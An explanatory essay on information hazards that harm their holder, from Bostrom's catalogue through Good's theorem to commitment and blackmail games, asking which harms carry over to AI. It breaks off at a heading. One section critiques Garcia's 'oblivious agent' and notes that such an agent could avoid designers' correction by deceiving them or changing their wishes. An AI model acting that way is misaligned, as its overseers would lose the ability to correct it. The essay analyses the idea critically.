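# Which harms of knowing depend on human psychology and which also apply to AI

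## How knowledge can harm the one who has it

An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises when someone finds or spreads true information. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave the term its standard definition and catalogued many types. Many of these hazards threaten people other than the knower, as when plans for a bomb endanger those who live near the target. Some threaten the knower, and a blackmail letter is a simple example. A blackmailer with an embarrassing document can get nothing from a target who doesn't know the document exists. Once she reads the letter, she has to choose between paying and exposure, and it seems she would have been better off if the letter had never reached her.

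If a blackmail letter reaches an AI system that handles a company's mail, whether the system would also do better to leave it unread depends on what makes reading it harmful. The letter works on a person partly through fear and shame, which a machine may not have. It also works because someone who has read the demand can give in to it, and the blackmailer knows this. That second part doesn't depend on human psychology. The other ways in which knowledge can hurt its holder also apply to AI or not depending on what causes the harm.

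### Which hazards fall on the holder

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He leaves out falsehoods, since many of the ways they do damage are obvious. He also leaves out commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, because the harm they cause does not come from anyone learning a truth. The definition therefore excludes a line hidden in a web page that tells an AI system to send money to a stranger, however much damage it does.

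An information hazard is by definition a risk, so it can exist even if no harm ever follows. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, an explainer on the concept, makes this point and corrects the common misuse of the term to mean only information that harms the person who knows it. Such information is a subset of Bostrom's concept and has no established name. We call these self-directed information hazards, meaning that the agent who holds the information is the one who would be harmed.

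AI researchers have also used the term for harm to others. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) adopted Bostrom's definition for cases in which a language model leaks or infers true facts, such as a firm's trade secrets or a patient's diagnosis. The disclosure harms the firm or the patient rather than the model.

These types from Bostrom's catalogue can fall on the holder:

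| Hazard | What happens to the holder | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction and temptation | Information pulls attention away, or leads the agent to act against its own considered judgement | A recovering alcoholic reads a vivid description of a great wine |
| Biasing | A true fact sets off or strengthens a bias, and beliefs become less accurate | People who saw a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many countries Africa has |
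| Role model | A bad example shapes the holder, even one who knows that it is bad | Young men across Europe killed themselves after Goethe published *Werther* in 1774 |
| Neuropsychological | Information does damage because of the particular way a brain works | Flickering light triggers a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy |
| Psychological reaction | Information lowers well-being directly, for example through sadness | A dying mother learns that her only son has fallen in a war |
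| Spoiler | Early disclosure ruins fun that needs ignorance | Bostrom's father guesses from his own father's hints who won a match he meant to watch later |
| Belief-constituted value | Knowing is in itself bad for the holder, apart from how it feels | Someone has a basic preference against knowing about a subject |
| Commitment | Knowing weakens the agent's ability to commit credibly to a course of action | In a game of chicken, a driver without a blindfold can still swerve, and the other driver knows it |
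| Knowing too much | Holding the information makes the holder a target | Those who found Stalin's wife dead, and knew the real cause, were in grave danger |

### What Bostrom ties to human minds

Bostrom's catalogue already partly separates human hazards from general ones. He puts commitment and knowing-too-much hazards among the adversarial risks, which come from dealings with enemies and rivals. He puts temptation, biasing, role model and neuropsychological hazards in a separate group, which he introduces as depending on "either irrationality or false beliefs". He explains that people are not perfectly rational and lack perfect self-control, so information affects them in ways besides improving their picture of the world. He limits the term "neuropsychological hazard" to effects that more "idealized" cognitive architectures would escape.

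Irrationality and false belief are different, and Bostrom's example of an ideological hazard (an idea that does harm by combining with other ideas already in place) shows why the difference matters. Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and that he ought to do whatever it demands. He then learns, correctly, that it tells its readers to drink sea water, so he drinks it. Bob reasons correctly from his premises, but one of them is false. A machine with the same false premise would go wrong in the same way.

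Knowledge can also harm an agent through weaknesses that aren't specific to humans. Bostrom describes an information-burying hazard, in which irrelevant facts make relevant ones harder to find, and he ties it to limited computational resources. He cites 1988 work by Markovitch and Scott on how excess knowledge can degrade the performance of some AI systems. Any agent that has to search its knowledge in limited time is open to this hazard.

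Bostrom includes a category for machines, the information system hazard, which covers viruses, worms and other inputs that disrupt a non-human system. He is concerned there with harm to the system's owners, its users and third parties who rely on it, so he says little under this heading about a machine that is itself worse off for what it has learned.

### Removing the cause to see whether the harm remains

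A simple test can help separate the harms that depend on human psychology from those that also apply to AI. The test is to identify the feature of the agent or its situation that produces the harm, then ask whether the harm would remain if only that feature were removed.

Flashing images trigger photosensitive epilepsy only in people whose brains are susceptible to it. In 1997 Japanese television broadcast a cartoon with an explosion drawn as a strobe light. By Bostrom's account, 685 children went to hospital by ambulance and 5–10% of viewers had mild symptoms, some of them possibly from mass hysteria. The great majority saw the same frames and came to no harm.

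Knowledge can also endanger people regardless of their psychology. Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, was found dead in 1932 after a quarrel with him, apparently by suicide, and the official cause was appendicitis. Two doctors who declined to sign the false certificate were later sentenced to death in an allegedly unrelated trial. They would have been in just as much danger without fear, bias or any other human failing, because their knowledge was dangerous only because the regime wanted to keep it secret.

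Applied across the table, the test turns up three sources of harm:

- **A weakness of the mind.** The agent reasons badly, loses control of itself, or has a brain that certain inputs can upset. The alcoholic with perfect self-control can read about wine all day.
- **A preference about one's own knowledge.** The agent simply wants not to know something, or not yet.
- **The presence of other agents.** Someone else treats the holder differently because of what the holder knows.

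*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) asks what almost any capable agent would want. It argues that such an agent will usually want information, with exceptions that depend on the agent's preferences and on other agents. Formal models define the value of information as the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it, and in those models the value is never negative. Their idealizations include the assumptions that the agent does not care about knowledge for its own sake and that other agents cannot see into its mind. If the first assumption is false, the agent may have ignorance of certain facts among its final goals. If the second is false, knowledge can spoil a commitment, send the wrong signal, or offend someone who has views about what the agent should know. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits Thomas Schelling's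 1960 work with the point that information can have negative value in strategic dealings.

Preferences should be kept apart from weaknesses because better reasoning does not remove a preference. A person who would rather not hear about her parents' sex life is making no mistake, and removing that preference would change what she wants. A very intelligent machine could also have a preference of this kind. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). By the same argument, a machine may lack all such preferences. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

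Grief fits the scheme less neatly, because a mother who mourns her son has made no error and it would be odd to call her love a weakness. The test still gives a usable answer. If she still wanted him to live but could not feel distress, his death would be just as bad by her own standards, but hearing of it would add no further harm. The psychological reaction hazard therefore requires a mind that news can hurt, which is a fact about how the mind works, though not a fault in it. She may separately have a preference about knowing. Some theories of well-being hold that a life goes worse if the person is ignorant of what matters most in it, and on such a theory the news could be good for her overall despite the pain.

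One piece of information can do harm through more than one source, so the test has to be applied to each harm separately. If the reader of the blackmail letter felt no dread, she would still face a demand from someone who can carry out a threat. She may also feel ashamed of what is in the document even if there is no blackmailer.

### Three kinds of AI

Even when we know which feature a harm depends on, we still need to determine which AI systems have that feature. A hazard carries over to a kind of AI if having the same information would make that AI do worse at achieving its own goals. "AI" can refer to very different systems, and the answer may well differ among three kinds.

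**An idealized agent**, the kind described in textbook decision theory, has stable goals, updates its beliefs correctly and never loses control of itself. Nobody has built one, but the idea is useful because such an agent has no weaknesses by definition, so any harm that still affects it must have another cause. Bostrom objects to calling the goals of an advanced AI "drives", because the word suggests an urge that willpower may or may not resist. People file their tax returns for good reasons, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. An agent whose goals all worked like that would not be tempted by a description of wine. It could still want not to know something, and someone could still try to blackmail it.

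**An emulation of a human brain** is at the other extreme. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a system's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A faithful copy would include whatever in the brain makes a person crave, brood or mourn, so hazards that need a human mind carry over almost by definition. Bostrom expects that such a copy might inherit the motives of its human template, but warns that copying could corrupt them.

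How much carries over would depend on which details the copy keeps. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models still largely omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling by substances such as dopamine. No one knows whether a copy without it could crave anything. Reading would at least cause no lasting rewiring in a copy whose connections never changed.

No one has yet emulated a human brain. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fruit-fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the model had over 125,000 neurons and that the company planned a mouse brain within two years. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, was more sceptical. A wiring map records which neurons touch and how often,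 but not how strong the signal is at each contact or how learning changes it, and the published brain model gives every neuron the same electrical properties, such as firing thresholds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by September 2025 researchers had mapped at most about one cubic millimetre of human brain at the level of single synapses, with 104 neurons fully checked. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher who had just written a 175-page report on the subject thought a running emulation of a human brain likely within the next few decades, but ruled out the next few years.

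**A language model trained on human text** is the kind of AI that people use, and the hardest to classify. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at continuing text that people wrote. The weights then determine how the model behaves. In use, the model reads the text currently available to it, called the context, which includes the user's words, any documents, and the model's own earlier output.

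Zanichelli and colleagues call a language model a simulation rather than an emulation, because it matches the outputs of what it imitates without necessarily having the causes behind them. A model trained on somebody's diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. So a language model may write like someone in mourning, or like someone about to give in to a drink, without having whatever produces grief or craving in a brain.

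A harm of knowing carries over to an AI if it makes the AI do worse by its own goals, and imitating people can be enough for that. If a model writes the excuses a tempted person would make and then acts on them, it does its task worse whether or not it feels anything. What a language model's own goals are is unsettled, so the task it has been given usually stands in for them. Experiments can test whether models pick up such human habits. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), for example, takes predictions from research on how people avoid unwelcome information and designs a test that would reveal the same pattern in a model.

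A language model also holds information in two ways, in its weights and in its context, and people have no exact equivalent. A fact learned in training is stored in the weights and can influence every conversation. A blackmail letter that the model reads in an inbox enters only the context, and it is gone when the context is cleared, unless the system has saved notes. While the letter is in context, the model also reads what it has already written about it, so an alarmed first sentence can shape the second.

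## When more information hurts a single agent

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected result of an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and then makes the best choice it can. The agent decides alone, with no blackmailer or rival. If knowledge hurts such an agent, one of the proof's assumptions must be false for it. Dropping the assumptions one at a time can therefore show which harms require a human mind.

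### Why free information can't hurt on average

Suppose an agent must choose between two projects. The safe one pays 5. The risky one pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 4 on average. An agent that must choose without knowing how the risky project will turn out takes the safe one and gets 5.

Now suppose the agent can first read a free report that reveals whether the risky project will succeed. Four times in ten the news is good, and the agent takes the risky project and gets 10. The other six times, it takes the safe project and gets 5. The average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, so the value of the information is 2.

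Torsell (2024) goes through Good's proof step by step in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The core of the proof fits in a small table, where each cell is a project's payoff multiplied by the chance of the news in that row.

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Good news (chance 0.4) | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Bad news (chance 0.6) | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 0.6 × 0 = 0 |

An agent that reads the report can pick the larger number in each row, which gives 4 + 3 = 7. An agent that decides blind has to pick one column and take all of it, which gives 5 or 4. Choosing row by row can never come out worse, because the reader is free to pick the same column every time. If f(k, j) is the number in row k and column j, then

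Σₖ maxⱼ f(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(k, j),

and this holds for any number of options and any number of possible results. The two sides are equal when one option is best whatever the news, so information has positive value only if it might change the decision.

The report doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, whether the project will succeed or fail. Good news then raises the chance of success from 40% to about 73%, bad news lowers it to about 14%, and an agent that acts on the report gets 6 on average. If the report is right only 60% of the time, good news raises the chance to just 50%. The two projects then tie, so the report is worth nothing.

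In the early 1950s, David Blackwell proved a related theorem that compares sources of information. If adding noise to one source turns it into another, every agent does at least as well with the original source, whatever the agent's goals and prior beliefs. For example, reversing a fifth of the perfect report's verdicts at random would turn it into the 80% report. Conversely, if every agent does at least as well with one source as with another, the second is a noisier version of the first. Good's result is the special case in which the second source is pure noise.

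Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. On one view, a probability is a relation between a claim and a body of evidence. The probability that a horse will win given a little evidence is then as correct as the probability given a lot, so it's hard to say why anyone should prefer to bet using the second. Torsell traces earlier answers to Frank Ramsey, who had a version of the theorem in unpublished notes, Janina Hosiasson, who published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage, who proved a form of it in 1954. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a label in poor light.

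All of this concerns the average outcome the agent expects before it reads, and a single reading can still turn out badly. With the 80% report, the agent takes the risky project and gets nothing 12% of the time, when choosing without the report would have yielded 5. A true but unrepresentative fact can mislead it in the same way. For each assumption that fails, the question is whether the agent should expect to do worse by knowing.

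### Costs and painful news

If reading the perfect report lowers the agent's payoff by 3, the agent averages 7 − 3 = 4, which is 1 less than it gets without the report. Any agent can lose this way, since reading always uses time, money, storage or computing power. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* gives the sea squirt as an extreme case. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

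Sometimes finding out destroys what the agent wanted to know about. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms borrows an example from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and he is sure it's dry because he lit it earlier to check, which used it up. Good's proof assumes that looking changes neither the world nor the agent's options. A robot that tested the match by lighting it would use it up too.

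A steady supply of free information can harm an agent too. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always learn more and always delay its decision. If it accepts every offer of free information, it never acts. The theorem covers an agent that gathers information and then chooses, so it doesn't justify gathering information forever.

News that causes distress is harder to classify. Suppose that learning of the risky project's failure causes the agent distress equal to 4 units of payoff. Bad news comes 60% of the time, so the distress lowers the agent's average payoff by 2.4, from 7 to 4.6. That is 0.4 less than if it had stayed ignorant.

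This calculation assumes that ignorance is painless. An agent that already worries about failure in proportion to its probability suffers 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 before it reads anything. Reading replaces that worry with a 60% chance of the full distress of 4, so the average suffering doesn't change and the information is worth its full 2 again. The agent can be better off ignorant only if reading would increase its average suffering.

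*The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, by Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, describes a psychological model from Golman and Loewenstein in which an unpleasant belief hurts more the more attention its holder pays to it, and surprising news attracts attention. Someone deciding whether to take an HIV test weighs the medical value of the result and the satisfaction of curiosity against the extra attention they would pay to a painful belief if the result were bad. If a bad result attracted no extra attention, they would have no reason in this model to avoid the test.

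In other models, people can choose what to believe until evidence settles the matter. A person with one parent who carries the mutation for Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of carrying it too. Before a test, she can persuade herself that the risk is close to zero, and a positive result would take that comfort away. An idealized agent can't believe something just because the belief is pleasant, so it would never have had that comfort. But anxiety can also make someone want information for its own sake. *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency* uses an anxious person as its example of this preference and examines whether such a person is likely to be consistent over time.

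A machine without feelings can't be distressed by news, but a designer could still make it avoid news by subtracting 4 from its score whenever it became certain of failure. The machine would then have a good reason not to read the report, because avoiding that certainty would be part of its goal.

### Knowledge that weakens willpower

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, studied an agent whose preferences change over time, so that it disagrees with its later selves but can't bind them. The agent can consume something that affects its future welfare, and it can find out how large the effect is. Carrillo and Mariotti showed that such an agent may stop learning before it has the answer, even though learning is free.

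The usual form of this disagreement is present bias. An example with invented numbers shows how it can make knowledge harmful. On Monday, a person can find out how much harm an indulgence offered on Tuesday would do her. Indulging gives her a benefit of 6 on Tuesday and a later harm of either 8 or 20, with equal chance. On Monday, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so she weighs them equally. She would rather abstain even if the harm is only 8, because 6 − 8 = −2.

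On Tuesday the pleasure is immediate but the cost comes later, so she multiplies the cost by β, a number between 0 and 1, and indulges if the result is less than 6, the value of the pleasure. If she hasn't looked, the expected cost is 14, so she indulges only if β is below 6/14, or about 0.43. If she knows the cost is 8, she indulges whenever β is below 6/8, or 0.75.

Suppose β is 0.6. If she doesn't look, the expected cost of 14 feels like 8.4, and she abstains. If she looks, half the time she finds that the cost is 8, which feels like only 4.8, and she gives in. Each time she gives in, she loses 2 by Monday's standards, so looking leaves her worse off by 1 on average. The results for other values of β, also measured by Monday's standards, are as follows.

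| β | Without looking | After looking | Effect of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Indulges: −8 | Indulges at either cost: −8 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.43 | Indulges: −8 | Indulges only if the cost is 8: −1 | +7 |
| 0.43 to 0.75 | Abstains: 0 | Indulges only if the cost is 8: −1 | −1 |
| 0.75 or more | Abstains: 0 | Abstains: 0 | 0 |

Ignorance protects only people with a middling amount of self-control. Someone with a β of 0.4 gives in if she doesn't know the cost, so she benefits a lot from the chance of learning that it is 20. With the numbers chosen here, Monday's self also has no use for the information, because she wants to abstain at either cost. If the lower cost were 2, indulging would sometimes be the right decision, and knowing the cost would have a benefit to weigh against the temptation.

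An idealized agent has no present bias (β = 1), so it never faces this problem. An emulation of a person would presumably inherit that person's β. It takes experiments to find out how strong present bias is in people and whether language models imitate it.

This harm requires that whoever decides whether to learn wants something different from whoever acts on the knowledge, which can happen without a weak will. *Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information* (Jakobsen, 2017) models this with two decision-makers whose preferences or beliefs may differ. One ranks sources of information knowing that the other will use them. A manager might keep a fact from a salesman who works on commission for this reason, and an AI system that hands its findings to another system with a different task could have the same reason to withhold something.

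Galanis (2021) shows that, for a broad class of preferences, an agent always welcomes more information if and only if it would have endorsed beforehand whatever choice it would make after each possible piece of news. Choosing on Tuesday to indulge at a cost of 8 fails this condition because the agent would have rejected that choice on Monday.

### Doubts about one's own updating

Good's agent is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. In Skyrms's example of how this assumption can fail, a captor is about to put a worm in a prisoner's brain. The worm will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows.

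In the project example, an agent that believed the reverse of the perfect report would choose the safe project when the risky one was going to succeed, and the risky one when it was going to fail. It would average only 0.4 × 5 = 2. If the chance of such a reversal is m, reading the report gives an average of 7 − 5m, so the agent does better not to read it when m is above 0.4.

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that agents have good reasons to be uncertain about how they will update, and that rationality can then require them to refuse free and relevant information. This can be true even if the agent would update without mistakes, as long as it takes the possibility of a mistake seriously.

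Before Ulysses reaches the sirens, he expects their song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he doesn't treat that future confidence as evidence about the rocks. Skyrms gives a condition that an agent meets if it regards a coming experience as genuine learning. If the agent supposes that it will end up giving some claim a probability of 0.1, then on that supposition it already gives the claim a probability of 0.1. Good's theorem holds wherever this condition does, even if the agent couldn't put what it learned into words. Ulysses doesn't meet the condition, so he arranges to keep the song out and to stop himself from acting on it if he hears it anyway.

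One argument that a rational agent must satisfy the condition is that, if it doesn't, someone who knows no more than it does can offer it bets today and tomorrow that together guarantee it a loss. Bostrom notes that, for such arguments in general, an agent loses little by being incoherent if it never bets or never meets a clever bookmaker. The argument also doesn't help Ulysses, because he is right about what the song will do to him, and trusting his future self more would lead him to wreck his ship.

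This break applies to any system whose beliefs can change for reasons other than evidence, so it doesn't depend on human psychology. Such systems would include a language model if a persuasive text could shift its answers even when the text gave no good grounds for the change.

### Limited memory

A textbook agent can also remember everything it has learned. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2020) asks how an agent with limited memory should learn. He calls a problem a small world if the number of possibilities is small compared with the agent's memory, and a big world if it isn't.

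In one of his examples, an agent tries to work out which of three equally likely states the world is in. Each day it guesses and then receives a signal that points to one of the three. The signal is right half the time, and the two wrong signals are equally likely. An agent with unlimited memory would eventually become certain of the truth. This agent has only three memory positions, and from one day to the next it can remember only which position it is in.

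One strategy is to remember the latest signal and guess accordingly, which makes the agent right 50% of the time. Another is to ignore the third state, never guessing it and discarding every signal that points to it. The agent then uses its three memory positions for "confident of the first", "unsure" and "confident of the second", and leaves a confident position only rarely. It can get arbitrarily close to being right 80% of the time when the truth is one of the first two states, but it is always wrong when the truth is the third. The average is about 53%, so the agent does better by ignoring the third state.

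By Leung's formulas, ignoring one of the three states helps as long as the correct signal is less than three times as likely as each wrong one. If it is four times as likely, paying attention to all three states gives about 67%, against 63% for ignoring one. As memory grows relative to the number of possibilities, the agent's results approach those of a perfect reasoner, and when there are few enough possibilities, it should ignore none of them.

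Leung suggests that some well-known human biases, such as overconfidence that survives repeated failure, resemble this kind of optimal ignorance. The agent in his model, however, is a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states and no human traits. Extra signals harm it only when it tries to keep track of them, because that takes memory it could use better elsewhere.

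Trimmer and colleagues use a salmon fishery to show that more data can also make predictions worse. The true model of a salmon population has many unknown quantities. If there isn't enough data to estimate them all, a simpler model that leaves out real influences may predict better. Other errors persist however much data there is. For example, if people's hobbies depend on both their education and their wages, a researcher who adjusts for hobbies will get a biased estimate of how much education raises wages.

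In both cases, an agent that understands statistics can look at the extra data without using it. The common-sense explanation of Good's theorem is that anyone can ignore what they have learned. That explanation fails if the agent processes information automatically, and such an agent may be better off never seeing the data. This could matter for language models, because a model calculates each new word from the text in its context and has no sure way to ignore a passage once it is there.

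### Imprecise beliefs and other theories of choice

Even an agent with perfect memory can have reason to avoid information if it handles uncertainty differently from Good's agent. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed several such cases in their 2008 paper *Is Ignorance Bliss?*

An agent with imprecise beliefs can give an event a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, separately, a second coin whose bias is completely unknown. The agent can bet on the fair coin, winning 6 on heads and losing 5 on tails. The bet is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent accepts.

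But before it bets, someone tells it whether the two coins landed the same way. If they did, the fair coin shows heads exactly when the second coin does, so the probability of heads, which was one half, could now be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true if the coins landed differently. An agent that judges bets by the worst case will now refuse the bet whichever answer it heard, giving up the 0.5 it expected to gain.

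This widening of uncertainty is called dilation. Grünwald and Halpern show in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent can avoid it by ignoring the information, even in some cases where the information is relevant. The agent could also commit in advance to taking the bet, but it would then have to accept a bet that looks terrible when the time comes. Galanis notes that an agent whose preferences are sensitive to this kind of uncertainty must either make later choices that conflict with its plans or let possibilities it has already ruled out influence its decision.

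A stranger case involves probabilities spread evenly over all the whole numbers, which violates one of the usual axioms of probability. Suppose someone draws two numbers this way, and the agent thinks either is equally likely to be larger. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger. Seeing the first number would therefore make the agent certain that the second is larger, and seeing the second would make it certain of the opposite. The agent knows this in advance, so it has reason not to look. No agent that considers only finitely many possibilities can have this problem.

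Whether more information can hurt an agent also depends on the agent's theory of choice. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it is likely to cause. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how well things are likely to go given that the agent performs it, so an act can rate well just because it is evidence of a good outcome. The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The opaque box holds the million only if an experimenter predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

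If the predictions are right 90% of the time, an evidential agent expects $900,000 from taking only the opaque box and $101,000 from taking both, so it takes only the opaque box. Skyrms then adds an offer to look inside the opaque box first, with the warning that the predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. After looking, the agent would take both boxes whatever it saw, because doing so would always add $1,000. Accepting the offer is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the agent refuses. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so looking does it no harm, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory in general.

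Evidential decision theory has serious defenders, so this break can affect a competent reasoner. But the example needs a predictor who can foresee what the agent will do, so the agent isn't quite acting alone.

### Goals that change, and goals that include not knowing

Good's proof measures the informed choice and the blind choice by the same goals, but learning can change an agent's goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not yet. He argues that most agents have reason to prevent changes to their final goals, because a future self with other goals won't pursue the present ones.

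Suppose reading the project report might lead the agent to take up a new pursuit that is worthless by its present standards. If the chance of this is more than 2 in 7, the expected result falls below 5, and the agent should decide without reading the report.

A textbook agent's beliefs are separate from its goals, so new facts can change its plans but not its goals. A language model stores facts and habits of behaviour in the same weights, so further training meant to change one may also change the other. Text that the model reads without being trained on it can also change its behaviour, but only while the text remains in the context.

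An agent's goals can also include not knowing something. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) proposes building this preference into AI systems to make them safer. The paper's "oblivious agent" has a hidden goal. The agent can submit a possible outcome and get back a score, but it can't examine how the goal works. It forgets the score once it has chosen an action, and it can't delete anything else from its memory. It also loses points for whatever it learns about the hidden goal. It would learn about the goal mainly from its designers' corrections, so it has reason to behave in ways they won't want to correct.

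Suppose the designers specified the hidden goal badly, so that it gives 10 points for an outcome they would hate and 6 for the one they intended. If they are sure to correct the agent for choosing the outcome they would hate, and the unwanted knowledge it gains from the correction lowers its score by more than 4 points, the agent scores higher by choosing the intended outcome. Garcia concludes that a sufficiently intelligent agent of this kind would follow its designers' intentions whatever hidden goal they gave it.

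That conclusion goes well beyond what the argument supports. The agent has a reason to avoid correction, and deceiving its designers is one way to do that. Garcia replies that a large enough penalty makes deception not worth trying for any agent that isn't certain to succeed. But the penalty has to grow without limit as the agent's chance of success approaches 100%. At 99%, the penalty in this example would have to be more than 400 points. He also admits that the agent might try to change what its designers want. The proposal is untested, and in 2024 he thought no existing agent could model other minds well enough for a test. Still, it describes a machine with no feelings that would have a reason to avoid true information.

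Such designs fall under Bostrom's 2012 caveat that the formal result assumes knowledge has no final value, or value apart from its usefulness. Final value can also be positive. An agent that valued understanding for its own sake would pay to read a report that could never affect its decisions, even though the report's formal value is zero. His other caveat, about agents that are transparent to one another, applies when an opponent can tell what the agent knows.

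### An idealized agent acting alone

An idealized agent by definition has no temptations, biases or shifting goals, but it may not meet all of Good's assumptions. For his theorem to apply, the agent also needs precise probabilities, confidence in its own updating, enough memory for the problem, and a theory of choice for which the theorem holds, such as causal decision theory.

If it has all of these, the agent should stay ignorant only because finding out would take more effort than the information is worth, or because its goals include not knowing. Easier reading would remove the first reason. The second is a preference, so better reasoning wouldn't remove it. When such an agent acts alone, most of the harms to the holder of information in Bostrom's catalogue disappear. It could still suffer from belief-constituted value hazards, from spoilers if it values surprise, and from useless facts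 that make useful ones harder to find.

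## When knowing something helps an opponent

An agent acting alone can ignore a fact that would do it no good. That may not be enough if someone else responds to the agent's knowing it. Good's proof uses the same table of payoffs whether or not the agent looks. But an opponent who knows that the agent has looked may behave differently, and then the table itself changes. Let f(k, j) stand for the entries when others think the agent hasn't looked, and g(k, j) for the entries when they think it has. The value of looking becomes

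Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) − maxⱼ Σₖ f(k, j),

which is negative if g is low enough, however well the agent reasons.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) writes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that someone facing a threat may be worse off with a working telephone, complete information or full control of their own money. In principle, they could escape extortion equally well by drugging themselves, moving somewhere remote, having a court freeze their assets, or breaking the hand they sign cheques with.

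### The driver who can see

In the game of chicken, two drivers, Ann and Ben, speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The payoffs below are invented, with Ann's listed first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ann goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose both can see and neither can commit to anything. If they use the same strategy, the only stable outcome is for each to go straight 10% of the time. They crash in one game out of a hundred, and each gets an average payoff of −0.1.

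Now Ann puts on a blindfold in full view of Ben. She can no longer judge the distance between the cars, so Ben knows she can't rely on swerving at the last moment. He can swerve and get −1 or go straight and get −10, so he swerves and Ann gets 1. That is 1.1 more than she could expect if she could see. This is Bostrom's standard example of a commitment hazard.

If Ben can't see the blindfold, he still goes straight 10% of the time. Ann then averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, so a secret blindfold gains her nothing. If both drivers put on blindfolds, they crash.

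Schelling compares such tactics to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", under which the two parties to an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. In bargaining, a party gains an advantage by losing that power early and leaving the other side with the last chance to avoid disaster. A driver who can see still has that chance. The tactic works if Ben prefers −1 to −10 and understands his situation, even if he feels no fear. Ann would be in more danger if Ben reasoned badly.

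### A letter worth not reading

The blackmail letter works similarly. Suppose preparing and sending it costs the blackmailer 1, he demands 6, and exposure would cost the victim 10. He has staked his reputation on publishing the document if she doesn't pay, and publishing costs him nothing more. Unless he knows otherwise, he assumes she will read the letter and pay.

| Victim's policy | What the blackmailer does | Victim gets | Blackmailer gets |
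|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and pays | Sends the letter | −6 | 5 |
| Never reads, and he knows it | Sends nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Never reads, but he doesn't know it | Sends the letter, then publishes | −10 | −1 |
| Reads but never pays, and he knows it | Sends nothing | 0 | 0 |

Not reading the threat leaves the victim 6 better off if the blackmailer knows she won't read it, and 4 worse off if he doesn't. Once he has committed to the threat, ignorance only stops her from choosing the option that is less bad for her. Schelling likewise says that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the threat already binds the sender. He advises soldiers facing a riot to avoid eye contact and not to blush at jeers, so that the crowd can see its threats aren't reaching them.

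A blackmailer who is unsure which victims will pay still profits on average if the chance of payment is more than one in six, because each letter costs him 1 and each payment brings in 6. Suppose he can't tell a hundred companies apart, and 20 of them would read the letter and pay. If he writes to all of them, he makes an average of 0.2 per letter. The other 80 each lose 10, even if they have firmly resolved never to open such letters.

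A victim who never reads her mail also misses everything useful in it. Refusing to pay would protect her just as well and let her read her mail, but only if the blackmailer believes she will refuse. He has reason to doubt it, since paying 6 is better than losing 10 once the letter has come. A penalty for paying can make the refusal believable. Schelling mentions that English law once treated paying off coastal pirates as a serious crime. In the blackmail game, a fine of 5 would raise the cost of paying to 11, and the victim would refuse.

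But the blackmailer could respond by demanding 4. Paying would then cost her 9 in all, which is still less than 10, and he would make a profit of 3. The fine has to be at least 9 to rule out every profitable demand.

The secret ballot protects voters in another way. A voter who can't prove how he voted can't show that he obeyed a threat, so threatening him is pointless. This protects him even though he knows about the threat and hasn't vowed to resist it.

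A victim who commits to refusing still loses 10 if the blackmailer misjudges her or wants to publish anyway, whereas a more flexible victim might have paid 6. Ignorance and commitment protect an agent only when the opponent recognizes them.

### Coercion without fear

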